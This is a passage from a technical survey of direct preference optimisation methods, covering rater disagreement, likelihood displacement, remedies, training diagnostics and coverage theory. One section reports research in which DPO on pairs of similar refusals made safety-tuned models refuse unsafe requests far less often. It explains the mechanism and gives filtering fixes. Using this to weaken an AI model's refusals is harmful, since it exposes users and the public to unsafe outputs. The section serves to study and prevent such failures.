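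The penalty restricts the offsets to the part of the reward that could not affect the model anyway. In the example, it forces A and B to have the same offset. Adding offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 to the implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Every pair then fits exactly, so the counts no longer affect the result, and θ is −0.50 both times. The argument relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large. At β = 1, maximising the RLHF objective directly would give a θ of about −1.0 and an average reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about half as far.

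Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO, 32.6% after DPO-Positive and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro itself, AuxDPO reached 52.0% and DPO 46.6%. Across three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO beat DPO at ranking held-out pairs in all 12 comparisons, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them. AuxDPO did especially well when only a few weights were trainable, as the theory predicts.

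The theory explains the gain less well for full fine-tuning. An 8B model has far more weights than UltraFeedback has responses, so it can probably fit every training pair. Offsets that met the constraint exactly would then have to be zero. In practice, AuxDPO only penalises violations of the constraint within each batch and adds a term that keeps the offsets from vanishing, so part of the gain may come from a looser fit to the labels. AuxDPO also needs more memory, about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs compared with 29 GiB for DPO. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether AuxDPO delays the fall in win rate on open-ended writing.

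Relaxing the logistic formula does not remove the underlying risk. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) relaxes it and still notes that, when no available model is exactly right, the one that fits preferences best may make a worse policy than another.

### When the optimum still favours the rejected response

A model that solves the RLHF objective exactly can still prefer the wrong response. At the optimum, the log-ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's equals the reference model's log-ratio plus the reward difference divided by β. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if this sum is positive for every pair in the data. For the pair worked through at the start, which has a reference log-ratio of −15, the sum is negative at β = 0.1 if 70% of raters favour the preferred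 response. The optimal RLHF model then favours the rejected response, whereas the exact solution of DPO with a binary label favours the preferred one.

The conflict is real, but the condition probably does not decide whether the two methods are equivalent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO works whatever the sign. If the labels reflect the 70% preference, the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85, which is also RLHF's solution. If the labels record the preference as certain, the two solutions differ even for pairs that meet the condition. Gopalan and colleagues likewise show that the methods are equivalent whenever the model can represent the true reward, whether or not the condition holds. The condition does identify the pairs on which even perfect training would leave the rejected response more probable.

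Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can stall while the gap between the two responses is narrowing but the preferred one is still less probable. For the same pair, the factor that scales each update falls from 0.50 to 0.18 by the time the two responses are equally probable. If the reference model's log-ratio had been −50, the factor would have fallen to 0.007.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, they report that 45.5% of pairs break the condition. This mostly reflects how often the reference model favours the rejected response, because the average reward term was only 0.20, which at this β implies a preference of 50.5%. Stronger preferences would lower the percentage, but perhaps not by much. A 73% preference would add 10 to the log-ratio, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47.

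Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for ranking the pairs as labelled. (Contrastive Preference Optimization, an earlier method, has the same abbreviation.) The resulting loss subtracts a margin from the reward gap:

$$-\log\sigma(u - m), \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

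The margin keeps updates strong for longer, and a large enough γ guarantees that the optimum ranks every pair as labelled. Anyone implementing the formula should check how the code scales these probabilities, because for a whole response with a log-probability of −60, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about $10^{26}$, which would be far larger than the reward gap.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO 28.9%, with 90% confidence intervals that did not overlap. Their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were closer, at 26.6% and 25.1%. The difference grew when Yang and colleagues first degraded the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20–40% of the data. DPO then scored 15–17% and CPO 24–28%. Yang and colleagues call CPO robust, but its score also fell, from 34.0% with the same judge and a reference model that had not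 been degraded.

A simpler fix, which replaces the reference model's negative log-ratios with zero in the DPO loss, scored 23.9% against CPO's 34.0%, so preventing negative targets cannot be the whole reason for CPO's success. CPO also enforces labels that are mistaken or reflect only a narrow preference, along with clear ones, which makes it poorly suited to noisy data.

### When raters differ

Suppose that 60% of raters slightly prefer A, by a reward difference of 0.5, and 40% strongly prefer B, by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater in the first group chooses A 62% of the time and a rater in the second group 2% of the time. Pooling all the comparisons gives A 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 38%. Other populations produce the same result:

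| Population | A's pooled share | Majority prefers | Higher average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A by 0.5, 40% prefer B by 4 | 38% | A | B, by 1.3 |
| Everyone prefers B by 0.49 | 38% | B | B, by 0.49 |
| 70% prefer B by 2, 30% prefer A by 6 | 38% | B | A, by 0.4 |

DPO learns the same gap of about 0.49 in favour of B from all three. We can't tell from the pooled comparisons which response most people prefer or which has the higher average reward, and majority voting would hide even the 38%. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no method can reliably learn to rank responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

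DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. IPO's objective uses the same measure. This ranking can favour a compromise that nobody much likes. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of raters love long summaries, a third love short ones and a third mildly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward, yet it wins 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative.

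As with IPO, the ranking depends on how the dataset samples responses. Shirali and colleagues estimated different political groups' rewards for the answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible harm. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case over all populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter $s$ (which they call β, though it is unrelated to DPO's) sets how reliably raters choose the better response. If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

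$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

At $s = 5$, a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the bound is 2.5. The best method can therefore guarantee only about 39% of the achievable average. The loss arises because the probability that a rater picks a response cannot exceed 100%, however strongly they prefer it. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that standard training gives weak preferences too much influence relative to strong ones.

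Under a KL limit, the worst case for DPO and RLHF, which are equivalent in this analysis, grows exponentially with $s$. In the example behind this result, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response C, which usually beats both A and B. A tiny minority loves B, while everyone else gets a little value from A and none from B. B can then beat C slightly more often than A does, which gives it a higher reward score. If the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit leaves only A and B to choose from, and training moves the model to B. The example depends on the dataset's responses differing greatly from those the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case is when the two match.

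Better feedback can recover some of the lost information. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that three-way choices can reveal types of rater that pairwise comparisons cannot. Suppose half of raters like formality and half dislike it equally strongly. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, as it would if all raters were indifferent to formality. But if raters choose among a casual, a neutral and a formal response, few pick the neutral one, whereas indifferent raters would pick it a third of the time. If rewards are linear in known features and the responses vary enough, one three-way choice from each of a very large number of raters identifies the whole distribution of preferences.

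Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating each rater's type and training a separate model for each type. They tested it on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. For the opposite types, plain DPO predicted 53% and 51% of choices correctly. EM-DPO predicted 52% and 55% correctly with pairs, and 58% for both types with three-way choices. These results were far below the 76–77% possible when the types were known. For the third type, plain DPO was more accurate than three-way EM-DPO, at 67% against 63%.

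### Preference cycles and Nash learning

Raters who disagree with each other can also produce a cycle of preferences, even if each rater is consistent. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, since A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, because B wins 65% of its comparisons on average, A 45% and C 40%. With a small β, a model trained with DPO would write B almost every time, and a model that always wrote A would beat it about 60% of the time.

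Nash learning replaces the reward score with a game between two policies. Each writes a response, and the one whose response raters prefer wins. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the example, that policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and it ties on average with any opponent. With a KL limit, both policies must stay near the reference model. Gölz and colleagues, who credit the method to Munos and colleagues (2024), proved that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, whatever the KL limit and however the dataset samples its comparisons. Its solution corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the ideas that direct alignment methods could borrow.

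This guarantee applies to the exact solution and to average utility. It does not show that a Nash-trained language model writes better text, and the exact solution may answer the same prompt very differently from one sample to the next.

### The case for a single score

A single reward score may still work well enough, because distortion measures the worst case across populations and real disagreements may be milder. Shirali and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B on the HH dataset, using three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A single reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Using DPO's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model lowered agreement by about 22 percentage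 points, compared with about 4 for ignoring the types.

Chidambaram and colleagues' experiment on opinion polls from four countries supports the same conclusion. Plain DPO predicted 68–75% of simulated answers correctly, depending on the country, and EM-DPO predicted 71–77%. Despite this similar accuracy, fairness differed. Under plain DPO, the worst-off group's reward was 3.18 lower than under a model trained for that group alone. This shortfall fell to 1.73 when the researchers combined the separate models in a way that limits the largest shortfall.

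A single score is therefore a reasonable default when the goal is average quality and raters mostly agree, but it is harder to defend when a minority has strong needs that differ from the majority's.

### Checks on the data

Counting how often each kind of response appears, and what it appears against, shows how balanced the comparisons are. Responses can be grouped by the model that wrote them, their length, and whether they answer or refuse. The next step is to train once on the data as collected and once with every kind of comparison weighted equally. If the win rate changes substantially, the result depends on how the dataset was assembled. Drawing both responses from the reference model also avoids the mismatch in Gölz and colleagues' example.

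Measuring agreement between raters requires several labels per pair and a record of who gave each one. Showing some pairs to the same rater twice, with a long gap in between, helps to separate lasting differences between raters from indecision. In the first population in the table of raters above, a rater would repeat the same choice 70% of the time, while two different raters would agree only 53% of the time. In the second population, where everyone has the same weak preference, both figures would be 53%. Raters should also be able to declare a tie. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that forced choices can make indifference look like disagreement.

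Repeated labels still do not determine which response has the higher average reward. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs populations that give identical repeated comparisons but have opposite rankings by average utility. If raters fall into recognisable groups, reporting a separate win rate for each group is safer.

A dataset with one pair per prompt cannot contain preference cycles, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Detecting them requires a sample of prompts with at least three responses each and several votes on every pair. Some cycles will arise by chance, and if raters flipped coins, a quarter of all triples would form one. To estimate how many cycles to expect if reward scores do explain the preferences, one can fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and simulate the same number of votes from it. If the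 real votes contain more cycles than the simulated ones, reward scores cannot reproduce the preferences, and Nash learning becomes worth trying.

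## Watching where the probability goes

Sound data and a well-chosen loss do not determine which responses training makes more probable. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, as in the example at the start. Because the model's probabilities sum to one, other responses must then become more probable. Likelihood displacement is a fall in the preferred response's probability during training.

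### Many models with the same loss

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. Response 1 beats response 2 in one label and loses to it in the other, and response 3 never appears in the dataset. If the reference model gives responses 1 and 2 equal probability, the loss is lowest when the trained model does too. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) and, in the limit, (0, 0, 1) all meet that condition. The loss is 0.693 per label in every case, but the last model always writes response 3, which no rater has seen.

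The general argument treats the log-ratios $\log\rho(y)$ as one long list $v$, with an entry for every possible response to every prompt. Each comparison $i$ becomes a vector $q_i$ with +1 at the winner's entry, −1 at the loser's and zeros elsewhere. Its reward gap is then $\beta\,q_i\cdot v$, and the total loss is

$$\sum_i g(\beta\, q_i \cdot v)$$

where $g$ is the logistic, squared or hinge function. Any change $w$ to the list that satisfies $q_i\cdot w = 0$ for every comparison leaves the loss exactly as it was. There are as many conditions as comparisons, perhaps 100,000, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token responses to a single prompt. The loss is therefore blind to almost every possible change. The probabilities still have to sum to one, but responses outside the data can absorb whatever the others lose.

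The example uses contradictory labels only so that the DPO loss has a finite minimum. With one consistent label the loss has no such minimum, but both responses can still be arbitrarily improbable at any given gap.

This argument shows what the loss permits, which may differ from what training does. If a model could adjust the score of each response independently, a small DPO step would always make the preferred response more probable, because its log-probability would rise in proportion to $1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)$. A neural network uses the same weights for every response, so this increase is no longer guaranteed.

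Rafailov and colleagues tested a small network on a tree in which it chose one of three actions at each step, much as a language model chooses tokens. The data contained a single preference between two paths through the tree. They first trained the network to imitate the preferred path and then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. With all three losses, the paths in the data became less probable, and some paths outside the data gained substantial probability.

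The same thing happens in language models, as the log-probabilities measured for GDPO suggested. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 0.5B on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, far longer than normal. Under DPO, the combined probability of the two responses in each pair gradually declined.

### Why similar responses fall together

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out the effect of one small DPO step. Up to a common positive factor, the log-probabilities change by

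$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) = g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how much an update that raises one response's log-probability also raises the other's. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$ and the product is 1.2. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes by −0.2 and that of the rejected response by −2.8. The gap widens by 2.6, so the loss improves although both responses have become less probable.

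Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed how large this effect can be with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this ten times for each pair of answers.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Where the probability went |
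|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes" and "Yeah", and other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other spellings of "sure" |

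Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" was benign even where the probability of "Yes" nearly vanished, because the probability moved to versions of "Yes" that differed only by a space or a lower-case letter. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" could cause catastrophic displacement, making the model answer "Yes". Results were similar with IPO, and with DPO on models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning.

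This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the model's current hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In an invented example, the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (2.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the step points along (−0.5, −1), which changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2.25 and "Yes" by +1. Subtracting one negative word's vector from the other's removes their shared meaning and leaves a direction that happens to favour the opposite answer.

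For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the model's hidden states over all the tokens of the preferred response to get $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_l$. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score predicts a large fall in the preferred response's probability, for much the same reason as in the gradient formula above. Computing the score takes one pass through the dataset before any preference training.

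To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the CHES ranking of UltraFeedback. In every model, the higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred responses lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses gained probability. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits between the texts and the product of their final hidden states, did not identify the harmful pairs. CHES depends on length because hidden states tend to point in similar directions, which gives a pair with a long rejected response a high score. A length-normalised version is therefore safer for filtering.

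Predicting where the lost probability will go is harder. Jian and colleagues argue that it flows mainly to the response that is already the most probable. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model and trained it on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out its most probable answer. The omitted answer still gained probability during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar "squeezing effect", in which probability concentrates on outputs that are already likely while both responses in the pair decay. The vectors also affect where probability goes, as the "No" and "Never" runs show. Multiplying a response's probability by 1.1 adds far more if it starts at 0.3 than if it starts at 0.0003, so the largest gains should go to responses that are already fairly likely and that the update also favours.

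### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for the same failure in safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and sampled two responses from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to pick the preferred response when both were of the same kind.

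DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the drops.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and the probability moved to compliant responses. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates dropped about as much as they had with the full dataset.

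Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Switching to responses from a varied set of other models, which human raters had labelled, prevented the drop too.

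This is strong evidence that similar pairs caused the damage, because removing them eliminated it. It is weaker evidence that CHES works as a general filter. The score mostly selected pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, which a trainer could find directly from the judge's classifications. Discarding 85–95% of a dataset also works only when the remaining pairs cover what the model has to learn. CHES should be more useful for open-ended data, where no simple classification identifies pairs that are too alike.

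### Whether a falling likelihood does harm

Rafailov and colleagues think some fall is normal and even necessary for improvement. The reference model has usually learned to imitate the preferred responses, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model itself. Averaged over such samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\rho(y_w)\big] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

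which is zero when the two models agree and negative otherwise. Any change to the model therefore lowers the average. If a model moves from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the average log-ratio over the reference model's samples is −0.51, even if the first response is much the better one. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the size of this fall, they found the same hump as with the KL divergence: a moderate fall accompanied improvement and a larger one accompanied decline.

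In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible result with larger models. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each method, and used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models that gave the preferred responses the highest likelihood did not perform best, and a curve with a peak fitted the results about 25% more closely than a straight line. High likelihood was associated with better recall of facts, and slightly lower likelihood with more varied output and better results on unfamiliar prompts.

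Another reason output can improve is that the fall in log-probability may be confined to a few tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on UltraFeedback. The log-probabilities of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each response had typically lost about 10. If a 200-token response loses 10 on one token and gains 0.02 on each of the others, its total log-probability falls by about 6, even though the model has become slightly more likely to write almost every part of it.

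The evidence of harm comes from tasks where few answers are acceptable. In the safety experiment, the probability lost by refusals went to compliance. In mathematics, Jian and colleagues trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy from 36.3% to 44.3%, and DPO then lowered it to 35.4%. DPO lowered LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy less, from 50.5% to 49.6%. These results are consistent with probability moving from correct solutions to incorrect ones, but they don't establish it, since DPO could harm a small model in other ways. Code should be similarly vulnerable because one wrong token can break a program, though this is inferred from the mathematics results, not measured.

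The two sides are compatible, because the likelihood of one text is weak evidence about the quality of what replaces it. Measuring the total probability of acceptable answers would distinguish the cases. In practice, that means sampling perhaps 20 responses to each prompt at every checkpoint and counting how many are correct, or how many refuse. The displacement is benign if this count holds steady or rises while the preferred response becomes less likely, and harmful if both fall. Open-ended writing has no such count, so only win rates can distinguish the cases there.

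### Remedies compared

**DPO-Positive** (Pal et al., 2024) subtracts a penalty from the reward gap whenever the preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\big(u - \lambda\max(0,\,-\beta\log\rho(y_w))\big)$$

In the pair from the start, both responses have fallen after training, to log-probabilities of −62 for the preferred response and −57 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.2, so the gap is 1.0. With λ = 5 the penalty is also 1.0, so the loss returns to its starting value of 0.693, and the push on the preferred response becomes six times the push on the rejected one. Once the preferred response is back at its reference probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss again. Cho, Oh and colleagues object that the easiest way to reduce the loss is then still to lower the rejected response's probability.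 In their small simulation, DPO-Positive kept the preferred response's probability from falling but hardly raised it in one case, and some unseen responses still gained probability.

**Bounded DPO** (BDPO), their alternative, limits how much the loss can improve by lowering the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. If $m$ is the trained model's share, the loss becomes

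$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\big(m\,\rho(y_l) + 1 - m\big)\Big)$$

With $m = 0.5$ and β = 0.1, driving the rejected response all the way to zero adds only $0.1\log 2$, or 0.07, to the gap. Any further progress has to come from the preferred response. For a single pair whose loss never rises above its starting value, $\rho(y_w)$ must be at least $m\,\rho(y_l) + 1 - m$, so the preferred response keeps at least half of its original probability. The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole dataset, where the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises. Cho, Oh and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on GSM8K:

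| Method | IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO scored highest each time, but each score comes from one training run. IFEval has 541 prompts, which gives a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the margins are suggestive at best. BDPO also doesn't solve the problem of false certainty. On a single pair, minimising its loss exactly gives the preferred response a probability of 1, whatever the value of β.

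**Bilevel training**, from Jian and colleagues, runs supervised and preference training together. The model's main weights keep learning to reproduce the preferred responses, while small added matrices learn the preferences. In each round, the algorithm takes several supervised steps to estimate the best attainable supervised loss, then penalises the model if its loss is higher. A second penalty applies when the rejected response's gradient is longer than the preferred one's, because the preferred response is certain to gain probability when its gradient is the longer. On GSM8K, bilevel training reached 49.3% with the Qwen model, 14 points above DPO, and 54.4% with the Llama model, 5 points above. BDPO beat DPO by only about 2.5 points on the same benchmark, but some of bilevel training's larger improvement may come from the additional supervised training.

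**Nonconvex f-divergences** change the penalty in the original objective. The KL divergence is a sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(\rho(y))$ over all responses, with $f(t) = t\log t$. Pipano and colleagues proved that the DPO loss is equally consistent with a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that narrower penalty, if a better response exists outside the data, the best model gives every response in the data at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ is the value of $t$ that minimises $f$. For $t\log t$, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37. Preventing this drop requires a function whose minimum lies at 1 or above, though they did not prove that this is enough. They chose $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which gives a loss called SquaredPO. This loss divides each implicit reward by $\rho(y)$, so a response that has fallen to half its reference probability has twice the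 effective β.

SquaredPO prevented the collapse in their summarisation runs. After four epochs, its win rate against the starting model was 51.0%, compared with 34.7% for DPO, though 51.0% also means that training had barely improved the model. Preferred responses still lost probability, but less than under DPO. Of those that fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. By the formulas, widening the gap to 3 at β = 0.01 by lowering the rejected response alone takes a drop of 300 in its log-probability under DPO, but only about 4 under SquaredPO. Much of SquaredPO's stability may therefore come from a far tighter limit on how far probabilities move, which a larger β in DPO might also provide.

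**Zeroth-order training** avoids the gradient of the preference loss on difficult pairs. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) first run DPO on pairs whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by more than 3. On the remaining pairs, their method, ComPO, tries 1,600 or more small random changes to the model's output layer. It tests whether each change makes the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, then uses the successful changes to choose the direction in which to move the weights. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.6% with DPO to 35.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and by 1 to 2 points for three other models. One of those, Mistral-7B-Instruct, dropped from 14.4% to 10.5% on Arena-Hard. Discarding the difficult pairs and skipping the second stage made little difference. In the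 pairs they tracked, log-probabilities moved in the right directions but by about 0.1 or less, so the benchmark gains are hard to attribute to fixing displacement. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also keeps difficult pairs, and reports that its method, MixDPO, outperformed DPO-Positive on UltraFeedback.

Im and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses, adjusted for length, near its original level. The penalty mostly restores the probability of the few tokens that fell furthest. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

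These results come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Removing pairs that are too similar has the clearest causal support, because it reversed a measured harm. DPO-Positive and BDPO are easy to try, and DPO-Positive also beat plain DPO in Gopalan and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro. Bilevel training is worth the extra computation mainly when answers have to be exactly right.

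### What to log during training

Most training software reports the reward gap, which cannot reveal displacement. To detect displacement, the trainer can compute the following quantities at every checkpoint on a fixed set of held-out pairs and prompts.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of preferred and rejected responses, separately | Both fall while the gap widens | Likelihood displacement |
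| Combined probability of each pair, adjusted for length and relative to the reference model | Steady decline | Probability is moving to responses outside the data |
| Largest fall of any token in each preferred response | Far outside the usual range | A few tokens account for the change |
| Entropy over the ten most probable next tokens | A rise turns into a fall | Other tokens are displacing those in preferred responses |
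| Total probability of the ten most probable next tokens | Decline | Output is becoming random, for example by mixing languages |
| Share of sampled answers that are correct, or that refuse | Decline | The displacement is harmful |

The two measures based on the ten most probable tokens come from Shi and colleagues, who found that both predicted declining performance. Entropy here measures how evenly the probability is spread. It rises at first as the preferred responses' tokens become less dominant, and starts to fall once other tokens dominate instead.

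A fall in the preferred responses' log-probability is a reason to read the tokens that fell furthest and to look at fresh samples, but it is not by itself a reason to stop training, since successful runs show it too. Training can continue if those tokens affect only the phrasing and the samples are still good. If the tokens determine the meaning of the answer, such as the "not" in a refusal or a digit in a sum, the next step is to check the CHES scores of the pairs they came from.

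## Guarding against responses the data do not cover

Developers can see in the logs that probability is moving to responses no rater has judged, but only after the shift has begun. Several methods try to prevent this shift by giving a response less credit when the data contain little evidence about it. This principle, called pessimism, comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones.

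### Coverage of one model and of all models

Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the dataset's responses came from. The coverage coefficient of a model $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right]$$

and a large value means poor coverage. A model that writes exactly like the dataset has a coefficient of 1. One that always gives a response making up half of the data has a coefficient of 2, and one that always gives a response making up a millionth of the data has a coefficient of a million.

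Theorists use this coefficient, $C$, to bound how much less reward a trained model earns than some comparison model. With $n$ preference pairs, the bound is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$. For a pessimistic method, $C$ is the comparison model's own coefficient (single-policy coverage). For DPO, $C$ is the largest coefficient of any model that training could produce (all-policy coverage).

With 100,000 preference pairs, rewards between 0 and 1, and a comparison model with a coefficient of 2, the single-policy bound is 0.004, ignoring constants. If training could also produce a model with a coefficient of a million, the all-policy bound is 3.2, which is uninformative because rewards can differ by at most 1.

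A single-policy guarantee protects against over-optimisation because it holds for every comparison model at once, so the trained model must come close to the best model that the data cover well. If the data came from the reference model, its coverage coefficient is 1, and the trained model cannot end up much worse than it started. The guarantee applies to the minimum of the loss, so training longer does not invalidate it. An all-policy guarantee does not offer this protection, because its bound becomes useless if training could reach even one badly covered model.

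### Why the KL penalty is too weak

DPO's derivation starts from a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near familiar text. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it cannot do this job. Suppose that the reference model writes some response once in a million times and training makes it more common. This is what the response adds to the KL divergence and to the coverage coefficient:

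| New probability | Added to the KL divergence | Added to the coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 250,000 |

The coverage coefficient is the chi-squared divergence in another form. (With the definition $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(\pi/\mu-1)^2]$, the third row would give 5,000, but β can absorb a factor of two.)

The coefficient grows so fast because it tracks the damage that an error in the learned reward can do. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward on the dataset's distribution, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

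$$\text{average error on the model's own responses} \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$$

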